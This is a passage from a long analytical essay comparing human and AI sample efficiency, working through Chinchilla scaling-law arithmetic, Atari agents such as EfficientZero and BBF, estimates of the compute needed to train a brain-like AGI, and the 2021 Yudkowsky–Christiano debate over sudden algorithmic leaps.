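The human brain is better evidence for premise 1, because it exists and runs on about as much power as a light bulb. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared it with current AI in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood (tokens are the words and parts of words that LLMs process). Developers train leading LLMs on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about 50,000 to a million or more times as many.

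Patel's other main example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He adds that even if the teenager's first sixteen years all count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues from the human brain that a fairly simple learning algorithm with very broad abilities must exist, though nobody has yet worked out what it is. His existence proof is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells, and that its connections start out random. He allows that others may dispute this and offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on it. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from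 chimpanzees. Yet humans used brains of that same design to invent farming, science and computers, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.

Humans are an existence proof that a physical system can become generally intelligent within one lifetime. How much data that takes depends on what one counts as data, which has long been disputed.

### What people already know

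Samuel Knoche argued in a 2026 LessWrong post, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, that most of the striking comparisons, like the Atari one, are unfair because they set a person with years of experience against a network with none. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours, for example, has already had nearly two decades of general training.

The best experimental support comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which players, given no instructions, had to make a figure climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and reach a door. They then redrew the game in several ways to hide particular kinds of information, without changing the layout or the shortest route to the door. For each version, they recruited 120 new players.

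| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| What each object was (all became plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces could be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What each object was (with misleading pictures) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Surfaces, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
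| Where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects and surfaces | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When every cue was hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Players gave up so often that the experimenters more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute figure may be too low if those who gave up were the slower players.

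Dubey and colleagues also tested an RL agent on a smaller version of the game, in case the redrawn game was simply harder to see. The agent, which received an extra reward for curiosity, did about as well when the pictures no longer showed what things were, where they were or where it could walk. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because it used a convolutional network for vision, and these networks have an assumption of visual similarity built in. The redrawing had mostly stopped people from using knowledge that the agent lacked.

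Strong assumptions can also mislead. In another test, the screen showed a robot and a princess, and the game also had hidden rewards. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The experiment supports Knoche's argument but leaves a large human advantage unexplained. In a simple version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, and about 6,500 once new textures hid what things were and how to use them. The RL agent needed about 4 million either way. Hiding those cues therefore reduced the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to roughly 600-fold. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game with every cue hidden, they would still have needed about 120 times fewer inputs than the agent. The remaining gap may come from knowledge that the experiment left intact,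 such as how falling works, what arrow keys do and the fact that games have goals. It may also come from a better way of learning. In addition, the agent dates from 2018, and later ones are far more efficient.

### Comparisons that allow for experience

Byrnes accepted Knoche's point about driving but said that it missed his argument. He thinks that no known general-purpose learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by thirty hours at the wheel. If one could, he argues, someone would have built self-driving cars that way, because it would have been much easier. In this comparison the algorithm also gets the equivalent of the teenager's earlier experience, so that experience would not explain the difference.

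Knoche replied that size might be what is missing. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied real driving and a few ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current on-board computer. Nobody has tried this, so his estimate and Byrnes's doubt both rest on judgment.

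Patel's figure for the cars also needs qualifying. According to Knoche, Waymo has driven about 200 million miles without a driver. At 25 miles an hour that is 8 million hours, or about 90 times as long as a sixteen-year-old has been awake, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than to four. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, or about 4,600 times a sixteen-year-old's waking hours at the same speed, but Tesla may not have trained on all of those miles. Both companies also train in simulators, and they may be aiming for fewer crashes than a newly licensed teenager would have.

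Patel also makes an argument that accounts for prior experience. Even after its general training, an LLM needs a lot of additional data to learn each new professional skill. Developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times during RL. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less instruction.

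On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. Both observations can be true because LLMs adapt quickly within a session, when their weights stay fixed, but slowly when developers have to change the weights to give them a lasting skill. People seem to do both quickly. If so, the clearest remaining gap between LLMs and people is in how quickly they learn lasting skills.

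Some like-for-like comparisons suggest that even this gap is smaller than it looks. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen cites work on networks trained on child-sized datasets and a comparison of chicks raised in virtual reality with a network given similar visual experience. He concludes that networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as brains do, which puzzles him because it leaves no obvious reason why LLMs need so much text. He is also unconvinced that children learn faster by choosing what to learn, since many choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

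### The senses and the genome

Patel's figure of 200 million tokens covers only language. Children also see, hear and touch things, and Knoche estimated how much information they receive through their eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, he counted the second eye as adding only a fifth. That makes 12 million bits a second, or about 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of twelve. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, a twelve-year-old has received about fifteen times as much data as a leading LLM.

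Patel instead puts all of a person's experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean LLMs get somewhere between 100 and 10,000 times as much data. Knoche was measuring something different, the signals in the nerve, and he acknowledges that they repeat a great deal over longer periods. Branwen thinks this repetition makes such counts meaningless, since someone who looks at a computer screen all day receives nearly the same picture throughout. He writes that attempts to measure the real content of an image usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

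People blind from birth are not much less intelligent than others, though they should be if general intelligence depended on all this visual data. Byrnes says deafblind people are basically as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need a missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully general intelligences. Branwen is more guarded, saying that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

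This is strong evidence that people don't need visual data, which makes up much of Knoche's estimate. It is weaker evidence about sensory experience as a whole. Byrnes believes vision supplies more than 99 per cent of what the senses send to the brain, though he says he hasn't checked the figure carefully. But Knoche guesses the other senses would roughly double his total, in which case a blind child would still receive more data than an LLM. Deafblind people matter most here because they lack both of the richest senses, but they still learn about objects and space by touching and moving around.

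Another defence of the machines is that evolution has already trained the brain. On this view a newborn resembles a finished LLM, and a fair comparison would include hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Patel answers that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model fills terabytes. The true figure is smaller still, since three billion base pairs at 2 bits each come to about 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so even if the genome described nothing else, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome therefore can't contain the results of training in the way that a file of weights does.

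But it could contain a good prior, which can be as short as "things that look alike behave alike". Hiding the evidence for that rule was one of the changes that most hurt players' performance in the platform game. Dubey and colleagues point out that the more a kind of knowledge helped their players, the earlier infants acquire it. Infants have a primitive idea of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they can't reliably tell a step from a cliff until they are about eighteen months old. Knowledge that appears at two months is either innate or very quickly learned. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce.

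The genome argument therefore rules out the explanation that people learn efficiently because they are born with most of what they know. They could still be born with assumptions and drives that make learning fast. This possibility fits Byrnes's view that there is a compact algorithm to be found, but it may be hard to find, since evolution had a very long time to search for it.

### Whether a larger network would be enough

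Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is a very large network. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading LLM. If a synapse is about equivalent to a parameter, which is a loose assumption, people might need less data just because their networks are twenty times larger. The standard scaling law for LLMs gives a rough way to check this.

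Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The next term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the last is the loss from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which was four times the size but was trained on a quarter of the data, using about as much compute.

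The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a graph, refitted the formula and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

With these values, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.075. If the network had unlimited parameters, the first term would vanish, and the model could reach the same total loss with a data term of 0.157, about 2.08 times as large. Because the data term depends on D raised to the power β, the amount of data could fall by a factor of 2.08^(1/0.3658), or about 7.4, from 1.4 trillion tokens to 190 billion.

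The same reasoning works for any model whose developers divided their compute in the best way. Training takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed budget a developer who makes the network 1 per cent larger must use about 1 per cent less data. At the best division the gain and the loss from such a change cancel out:

α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term. Removing it lets the data term grow by a factor of 1 + β/α, which gives

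data saving = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

| Constants | α | β | Data saving with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main fit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five outlying runs included | 0.345 | 0.452 | 6.4 times |

Chinchilla's 7.4 differs slightly from the 7.1 in the table because the model wasn't quite at the best division under the new constants. Patel's version of the calculation gives a factor of about 10, which is a little high. A network with twenty times the parameters, the ratio in his comparison with the brain, would save only a factor of about 4.

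If the scaling law holds, size alone can't explain why people learn from so much less data than LLMs. Even when Patel counts the data from all the senses, people need at least 100 times less than leading LLMs, and unlimited parameters would reduce what an LLM needs by less than a factor of ten. Patel concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve.

The saving depends on which model is used for comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model might have 7 billion parameters and be trained on 14 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a network of unlimited size could match it with about 80 billion tokens, a saving of more than 170 times. The small model would have learned little from most of its data. Part of the gap between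 people and real LLMs therefore reflects a commercial choice to train small models. But 80 billion tokens is still 400 times the language a person takes in by adulthood.

There is also some doubt about extending the law to an infinite network, which is far beyond the models used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's recommended split of compute between model size and data holds up well when researchers vary the analysis. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's loss predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute of the models used to fit it.

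The formula also fits worst for models with little data for their size, which is the case that matters most here. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main analysis because the formula described them badly. These runs had the least data for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others trained with similar compute. The brain, with 100 trillion synapses, has only about 0.001 tokens per synapse even if its experience amounts to 100 billion tokens. If very large networks generally do this badly on little data, the real saving from size would be less than sevenfold. But nobody knows why those runs went wrong, and they might have succeeded with different training.

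Branwen suggests training an extremely large network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with much bigger changes to the weights at each step than developers normally use. He expects the network to perform poorly for most of its training and then generalise much as people do. Size would then be the explanation after all, because the scaling law would describe only the usual way of training. He calls the idea speculative and says that testing it would take models with several trillion parameters.

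Equal loss may also be the wrong standard for a person. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far more capable at most other things. A learner could match human abilities without matching an LLM's loss, and we can't use the formula to estimate how much data that would take.

A new paradigm might change the constants themselves, which come from one kind of network, the transformer, trained to predict text. Halving B would cut the data needed by a factor of about 6.7, almost as much as unlimited parameters would. Dividing B by about 5 would close a hundredfold gap, and dividing it by about 29 would close a ten-thousandfold gap. *Foom & Doom 1* cites a smaller-scale precedent from a well-known 2020 study, in which transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, followed different curves. But Branwen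 observes that transformers and convolutional networks have similar exponents, and that researchers have found it hard to make lasting improvements. No known change of architecture has produced a gain as large as premise 1 requires.

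## Whether learning from less data also takes less computing power

A learner could need as little data as a person and still require a data centre to train, because most known ways of getting more from each sample add computation. Premise 2 requires either a method that avoids this extra computation or a total so small that the extra doesn't matter. Atari agents illustrate this trade-off, since researchers have published both the amount of play and the training time.

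### What it costs to save a sample on Atari

The simplest way to save data is to train on the same sample more often. DQN makes one update for every four steps of play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, a model-free agent that makes eight updates for every step, 32 times as many as DQN. So many updates make a network fit its earliest experience too closely, so BBF partly resets its weights after every 40,000 updates and retrains on stored play.

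BBF's network is also larger, with 15 layers that are each four times the standard width for that design, so every update takes more operations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network first among BBF's changes and the extra updates second. But size did not help on its own. BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, did best at one or two times the standard width, while BBF kept improving up to about four times.

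EfficientZero spends most of its computation on search, especially when re-analysing old play, which Ye and colleagues call their main bottleneck. Their settings allow a rough estimate of how much search this takes. Training takes 120,000 updates, each on 256 recorded situations, so the agent draws about 31 million situations from 100,000 steps of play, using each step about 300 times. It searches again from nearly all of them, with 50 simulations per search, which makes at least 1.5 billion simulated steps, or 15,000 for every real one.

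Ye and colleagues limited the computing power this required by using a tiny network. Training took four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) seven hours per game, or 28 GPU-hours. By their account, MuZero needed 64 of Google's AI chips for 12 hours, and it trained on far more game play.

*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a tuned version of Rainbow, a model-free agent based on DQN. The tuned version learned from 100 times as much play as EfficientZero.

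| Agent | Steps of play per game | GPU-hours per game | GPU-seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Rainbow | 10 million | 7.5 | 0.003 |
| EfficientZero | 100,000 | 28 | 1.0 |
| BBF | 100,000 | 6 | 0.2 |

EfficientZero used about 370 times as much GPU time as Rainbow for each step of play. It needed only a hundredth of the steps, so its total GPU time was nearly four times as large. These ratios are rough because the agents ran on different GPUs. Rainbow also had the higher median score, 2.06 against 1.09, though over 53 games rather than 26. Anyone with a free simulator would therefore have done better to use more data.

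The trade-off between data and compute can improve. BBF roughly matched EfficientZero's score with the same amount of play and less than a quarter of the GPU time. It also doubled SR-SPR's score with nearly the same compute. Removing a component that multiplied the operations in each pass through the network by 2.5 without improving scores helped keep BBF's compute down. *EfficientZero V2* takes its value targets from searches that the agent already runs to improve its policy, whereas the original agent ran extra ones. These changes save both data and compute, but only by a few times compared with agents that had been wasteful, while Premise 2 requires both to fall by orders of magnitude.

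### Training language models on limited text

LLM developers can make the same trade. Knoche notes that training a model on four passes through the same text lowers its loss almost as much as training it on four times as much new text. Both take the same number of operations, so repetition saves data but not compute.

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how well a language model could perform when trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made the model worse, because it memorised its training data. They prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual, and then combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with 200 million tokens, as compute grew without bound, the full recipe would approach the performance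 that their baseline needed about five times as much data to reach. This saving is small compared with the difference between how much data LLMs and people need.

Knoche describes another method, from 2025, in which a second model learns to turn one document into a related one and then writes new training text from the original text. The method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Finding related documents, training the second model and generating the text all take computing power.

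Some methods reduce both the data and the computing power needed. In a 2026 experiment that Knoche cites, researchers first trained a model briefly on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and ended up predicting it slightly better. Knoche expects such methods to become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

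### Byrnes's gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that roughly one gaming GPU could train an AGI and run it at human speed, but he doesn't base this on any existing algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he also expects such an AGI to need a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. For his reasons, he refers readers to his earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mostly about the compute needed to run such a system.

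That post treats the brain's computation as an upper limit. Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes lowers the maximum number of spikes to 10^14 per second because he thinks the higher estimates of how many synapses there are and how often they fire are mistaken. He allows 1 FLOP per spike, partly because, on one plausible account, a synapse does the equivalent of a few logical ANDs and ORs. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. The RTX 4090, a top gaming GPU when he wrote, can do 8.3 × 10^13.

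Byrnes considers this limit generous because programmers would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. By analogy, he would divide the limit by perhaps another 100 for using the brain's method without simulating its cells, though he says he is giving no justification for this factor.

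The GPU must also hold what the system knows. Byrnes first estimated that an adult's stored knowledge takes up no more than about 10 gigabytes, mainly by comparison with LLMs. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the first figure but not the second. Byrnes kept his conclusion, saying that he had already left room for errors of this size.

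One commenter objected to counting stored knowledge, because the brain uses about 10^14 synapses and a GPU would have to fetch a value for each of them from memory many times a second. By the commenter's estimate, this would take about 100 RTX 4090s. The commenter also put the arithmetic at 10^17 FLOP per second, because GPUs work best on dense grids of numbers and would spend most of their operations on connections that the brain doesn't have. Byrnes had raised the possibility in the post that most knowledge is dormant at any moment, so a program might not need to fetch it all. In his reply, he disputed that the brain gets much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, and said the reverse seemed true to him. Nobody can settle the disagreement without knowing the algorithm.

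Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC from 2023 could run an AGI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate was for about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. The first version might need much more computing power. If he was wrong, he thought the most likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle that saves the brain orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with more hardware.

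Yudkowsky has made a more extreme claim. Byrnes quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI running on a 1995 home computer, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years. This is a guess about the limits of programming, and Byrnes knew of no written justification for it. It is weak evidence about how much computing power an early system would need.

### The price of a human lifetime

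If a new learner were as efficient as the brain and needed as much experience as a person, its training cost would follow from the brain's speed:

training compute = operations per second × seconds of learning

Carlsmith's two ranges multiply to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^15. For the length of a lifetime, a commenter on Byrnes's post used 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Together these give 10^24 FLOP. A recent data-centre GPU has a peak of around 10^15 low-precision operations per second. If it sustains 40 per cent of that in training, the time needed is

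10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 694,000 hours

One GPU would take 79 years and a thousand would take 29 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, either would cost about $1.4 million. Other estimates of the brain's computation would give very different results.

| Source of the estimate | FLOP per second | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
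| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | 6,900 | $14,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^15 | 10^24 | 694,000 | $1.4 million |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^26 | 208 million | $417 million |

The last row uses the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in early 2023 for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, rather than an estimate from neuroscience. Even without that row, the cost of training varies by a factor of 10,000, from an amount a hobbyist could pay to one that only a large company or a government could afford. Estimates of the brain's computation therefore don't settle whether premise 2 is true.

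The table also covers only one successful run of a known algorithm, and researchers would have to run failed experiments first. To finish in 29 days, the learner would have to go through 32 years of experience about 400 times faster than real time, or many copies would have to pool what they learned. LLM training is easy to divide among GPUs because all the text exists at the start, but learning from a single continuous life might not be.

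The same arithmetic shows that Byrnes's upper limit alone doesn't support his claim about training. At 10^14 FLOP per second, twenty years of learning takes 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An RTX 4090 at its peak speed would need 24 years to perform that much computation, because it runs slightly slower than 10^14 FLOP per second.

His thousandfold saving implies a smaller total, but how much smaller depends on which model is used for comparison. Chinchilla, from 2022, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula in the previous section, and a thousandth of that would take the card about 12 weeks. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training the same year, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that would take nearly eight years. So for one card to finish in a few months, Byrnes needs most of the factor of 100 that he didn't justify. If he is wrong about that factor but right about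 the upper limit, a hundred such cards, which a small company could afford, could do the work in about three months, provided it can be divided among them.

### Knoche's reply and Byrnes's answers

Knoche thinks training an AGI will probably take more than a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. He does not derive this figure. He argues that known mechanisms, such as world models, search, replay and larger networks, explain most of why humans learn from less data, and that most of these mechanisms require more compute. He describes the brain as an enormous network that receives little data, which would be an inefficient use of a fixed amount of compute but makes sense for an animal with a short life.

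He also doubts that the brain has a learning rule that would save computation on a GPU. Neuroscientists have proposed several alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. These alternatives suit slow, noisy cells that can communicate only with their neighbours. GPUs don't have those constraints, and many of the alternatives need extra passes through the network or additional helper networks.

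Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain efficiency and AI, had given Byrnes a similar estimate of about 1,000 GPUs for training, but he based it on memory needs rather than arithmetic.

Byrnes replied to Knoche in the comments that he expects low compute mainly because of his guess about how much computation the brain does, rather than because of sample efficiency. He also denied that replay in people works as it does in EfficientZero. He argued that someone who plays chess in their head or goes over an old memory has mostly stopped attending to the world, so the rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding thousands of hidden steps to each real one. Another commenter asked whether people might run unconscious simulations orders of magnitude faster than real life, which Byrnes found implausible.

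He rejects the view that the brain is a gigantic LLM whose size explains both its intelligence and its sample efficiency, because brains keep learning throughout life, use model-based RL and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He concedes that the view is coherent.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about the brain's computation. Anything the brain does to learn from less data, including any unconscious rehearsal, uses its own operations, so an estimate of its total computation already includes it. If researchers found the brain's algorithm and it ran as efficiently on a GPU, the extra computation Knoche describes would not need to be added to that estimate. Knoche's argument is about algorithms that researchers already know or can foresee. It is persuasive for those, and the Atari and LLM results mostly support it.

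Evolution supplied the brain with drives and a good starting design. Knoche thinks that AI developers would have to use some computation, not counted in the lifetime total, to replace them. Byrnes expects that a small team could find what is needed by trial and error.

Knoche concludes that new algorithms are unlikely to make compute governance irrelevant, but three orders of magnitude is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A thousand RTX 4090s at peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 weeks, and such an installation would be tiny compared with the data centres that train leading LLMs. Knoche says "at least" three orders, so he may have much more in mind. But if the true figure is close to his minimum, the learner would need more computing power than fits in a basement, though not enough to attract attention.

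### Gains that depend on scale

The history of LLMs gives some evidence of how much a new algorithm can help someone with little compute. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than a further tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

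Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older kind of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated this trend to the largest models, they could account for a total gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the change to transformers. The gains for small models had been much smaller.

To illustrate this effect with invented numbers, suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the new method needs a third as much compute as the old one in a run of 10^18 FLOP, its advantage will grow from 3 times to 192 times (3 × 2^6) in a run of 10^24 FLOP.

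This supports Byrnes's view that a new paradigm can follow a different curve. It counts somewhat against his view that the new paradigm will need little compute, because the transformer helped large projects much more than small ones. If the next paradigm does the same, a researcher with one GPU will gain only modestly, and the companies with the largest clusters will gain the most. But this is only one transition, between two kinds of text predictor, and an algorithm modelled on the brain could behave differently.

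### Training a system and running it

Claims about what fits on a gaming GPU often concern running a finished system, which can be much cheaper than training it. In the middle case above, training would cost $1.4 million. Running one such system at human speed would take two or three data-centre GPUs and cost about $5 an hour if it needed 10^15 FLOP per second, or 250 GPUs and $500 an hour if it needed 10^17.

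The ratio of training computation to running computation is far smaller for people than for LLMs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from LLMs, had put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Some people argue that a network as large as the brain ought to train for millions of years, and that humans stop early only because they die. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is the main reason.

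Knoche is much less confident about running costs than about training costs. Developers already train small models heavily to save on running costs, so an AGI might run on a consumer GPU that could never have trained it. In a modest example, Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate their group of models. The single model was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining the models.

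Knoche adds that a small model of this kind probably couldn't improve itself much on the same card, because continued learning would again require replay, planning and updates to its world model. Byrnes regards such learning during use as essential to real AGI, but guesses that it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the brain's signals. If he is right, the system could also go on learning on a card that could run it. Byrnes expects the trained weights to leak eventually, so even if only a few companies could afford the original training, many more people could then afford to train the system further.

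## Whether a leap could come from a little-noticed line of research

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could carry one small project far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to come from many small improvements, spread across an economy whose firms trade with and copy one another, so that no single project would get far ahead.

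Yudkowsky later said that arguing with Hanson had made him much too conservative about how soon AI would arrive. By 2021 he also granted that many of the interesting results were coming from people who spent heavily on computing power, which had been much less true in 2008. He blamed this on the limitations of researchers rather than on anything basic about computer science, but said such limitations often last.

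### EfficientZero as a counterexample

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the question in November 2021, in an online discussion with several other researchers. Christiano thought that giant jumps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and that many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky said that the newly published EfficientZero result, if true, falsified this view for modern AI. EfficientZero had learned Atari games from 100,000 steps, while MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, and he believed that DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero.

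The size of the jump depended on how one measured it. Karnofsky took the upper limit to be 2,000 times, dividing 200 million frames by 100,000 steps. Each step covers four frames, so the true ratio is 500. Even that is a poor measure, because MuZero had used its extra play to reach higher scores. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the scores in the paper, which were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought this figure was meaningless. He wanted to know how many frames the previous best method would need to match EfficientZero, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. Shah warned that Atari agents often stop improving however long they train, so an older agent might never catch up, and the ratio would then be undefined.

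Nobody had measured how many samples MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. Yudkowsky asked the EfficientZero paper's first author, who replied that the necessary runs would take too much time and computing power. Branwen extrapolated from a graph and guessed that the version of MuZero that replays old experience would need about four times as many samples as EfficientZero. The version without replay needed 20 billion frames to reach its full performance, a hundred times as many as the version with replay, so using it for the comparison would have made the advance look much larger.

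Christiano also doubted that MuZero was the right agent for comparison. The earlier record on this test belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group, and MuZero had not held the record even when it was published. Christiano guessed that an academic would have expected combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's search to save many samples but use more compute, and would have said that nobody had tried it because MuZero was hard to reimplement.

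He estimated that the record had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold with EfficientZero. These gains multiply to a factor of 32 over three years, or about 3.2 per year, so the latest one was only slightly above average. Karnofsky contrasted this with a sequence of 4, 2 and 100, which would have broken the trend. Christiano suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, but he didn't think that would be very surprising on a test that few people had worked on and where results had been improving quickly all along.

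He said it would have counted against him if DeepMind had worked at least as hard on this problem after MuZero and made little progress. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a big advance. That does not seem to have happened. Beth Barnes, another participant, asked a friend at DeepMind why the company hadn't already used EfficientZero's consistency loss. The friend said that DeepMind had tried the idea before it was concerned with data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. At almost the same time as EfficientZero, DeepMind published a similar method of its own, tested on harder environments. According to Christiano, its paper also showed that adding SPR's kind of prediction to MuZero gave roughly a twofold improvement.

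Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He had first thought the jump was tenfold to a hundredfold, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. He said a tenfold gain could drive the kind of sudden progress he had in mind. Three weeks later he conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

A Bayes point is a small shift in the odds between two views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives a 10 per cent chance that a given result will be a big jump, and Yudkowsky gives 30 per cent. If it is a jump, the odds shift towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 3. If it isn't, they shift towards Christiano's by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Four or five ordinary results would then cancel one jump. Yudkowsky made the same point without numbers. He said that even jerky progress looks smooth in most weeks, so he expected to lose a few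 Bayes points most of the time and win them back once every year or two. This is fair, but it means one Atari paper could never have settled the argument.

### Crowded and neglected fields

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view assumed that world-changing AI would come from mainstream research, rather than from some "weird corner" where other methods had been more profitable a few months earlier. Christiano said his view definitely depended on something like this. He expected the decisive line of research to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He thought sample-efficient Atari play was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

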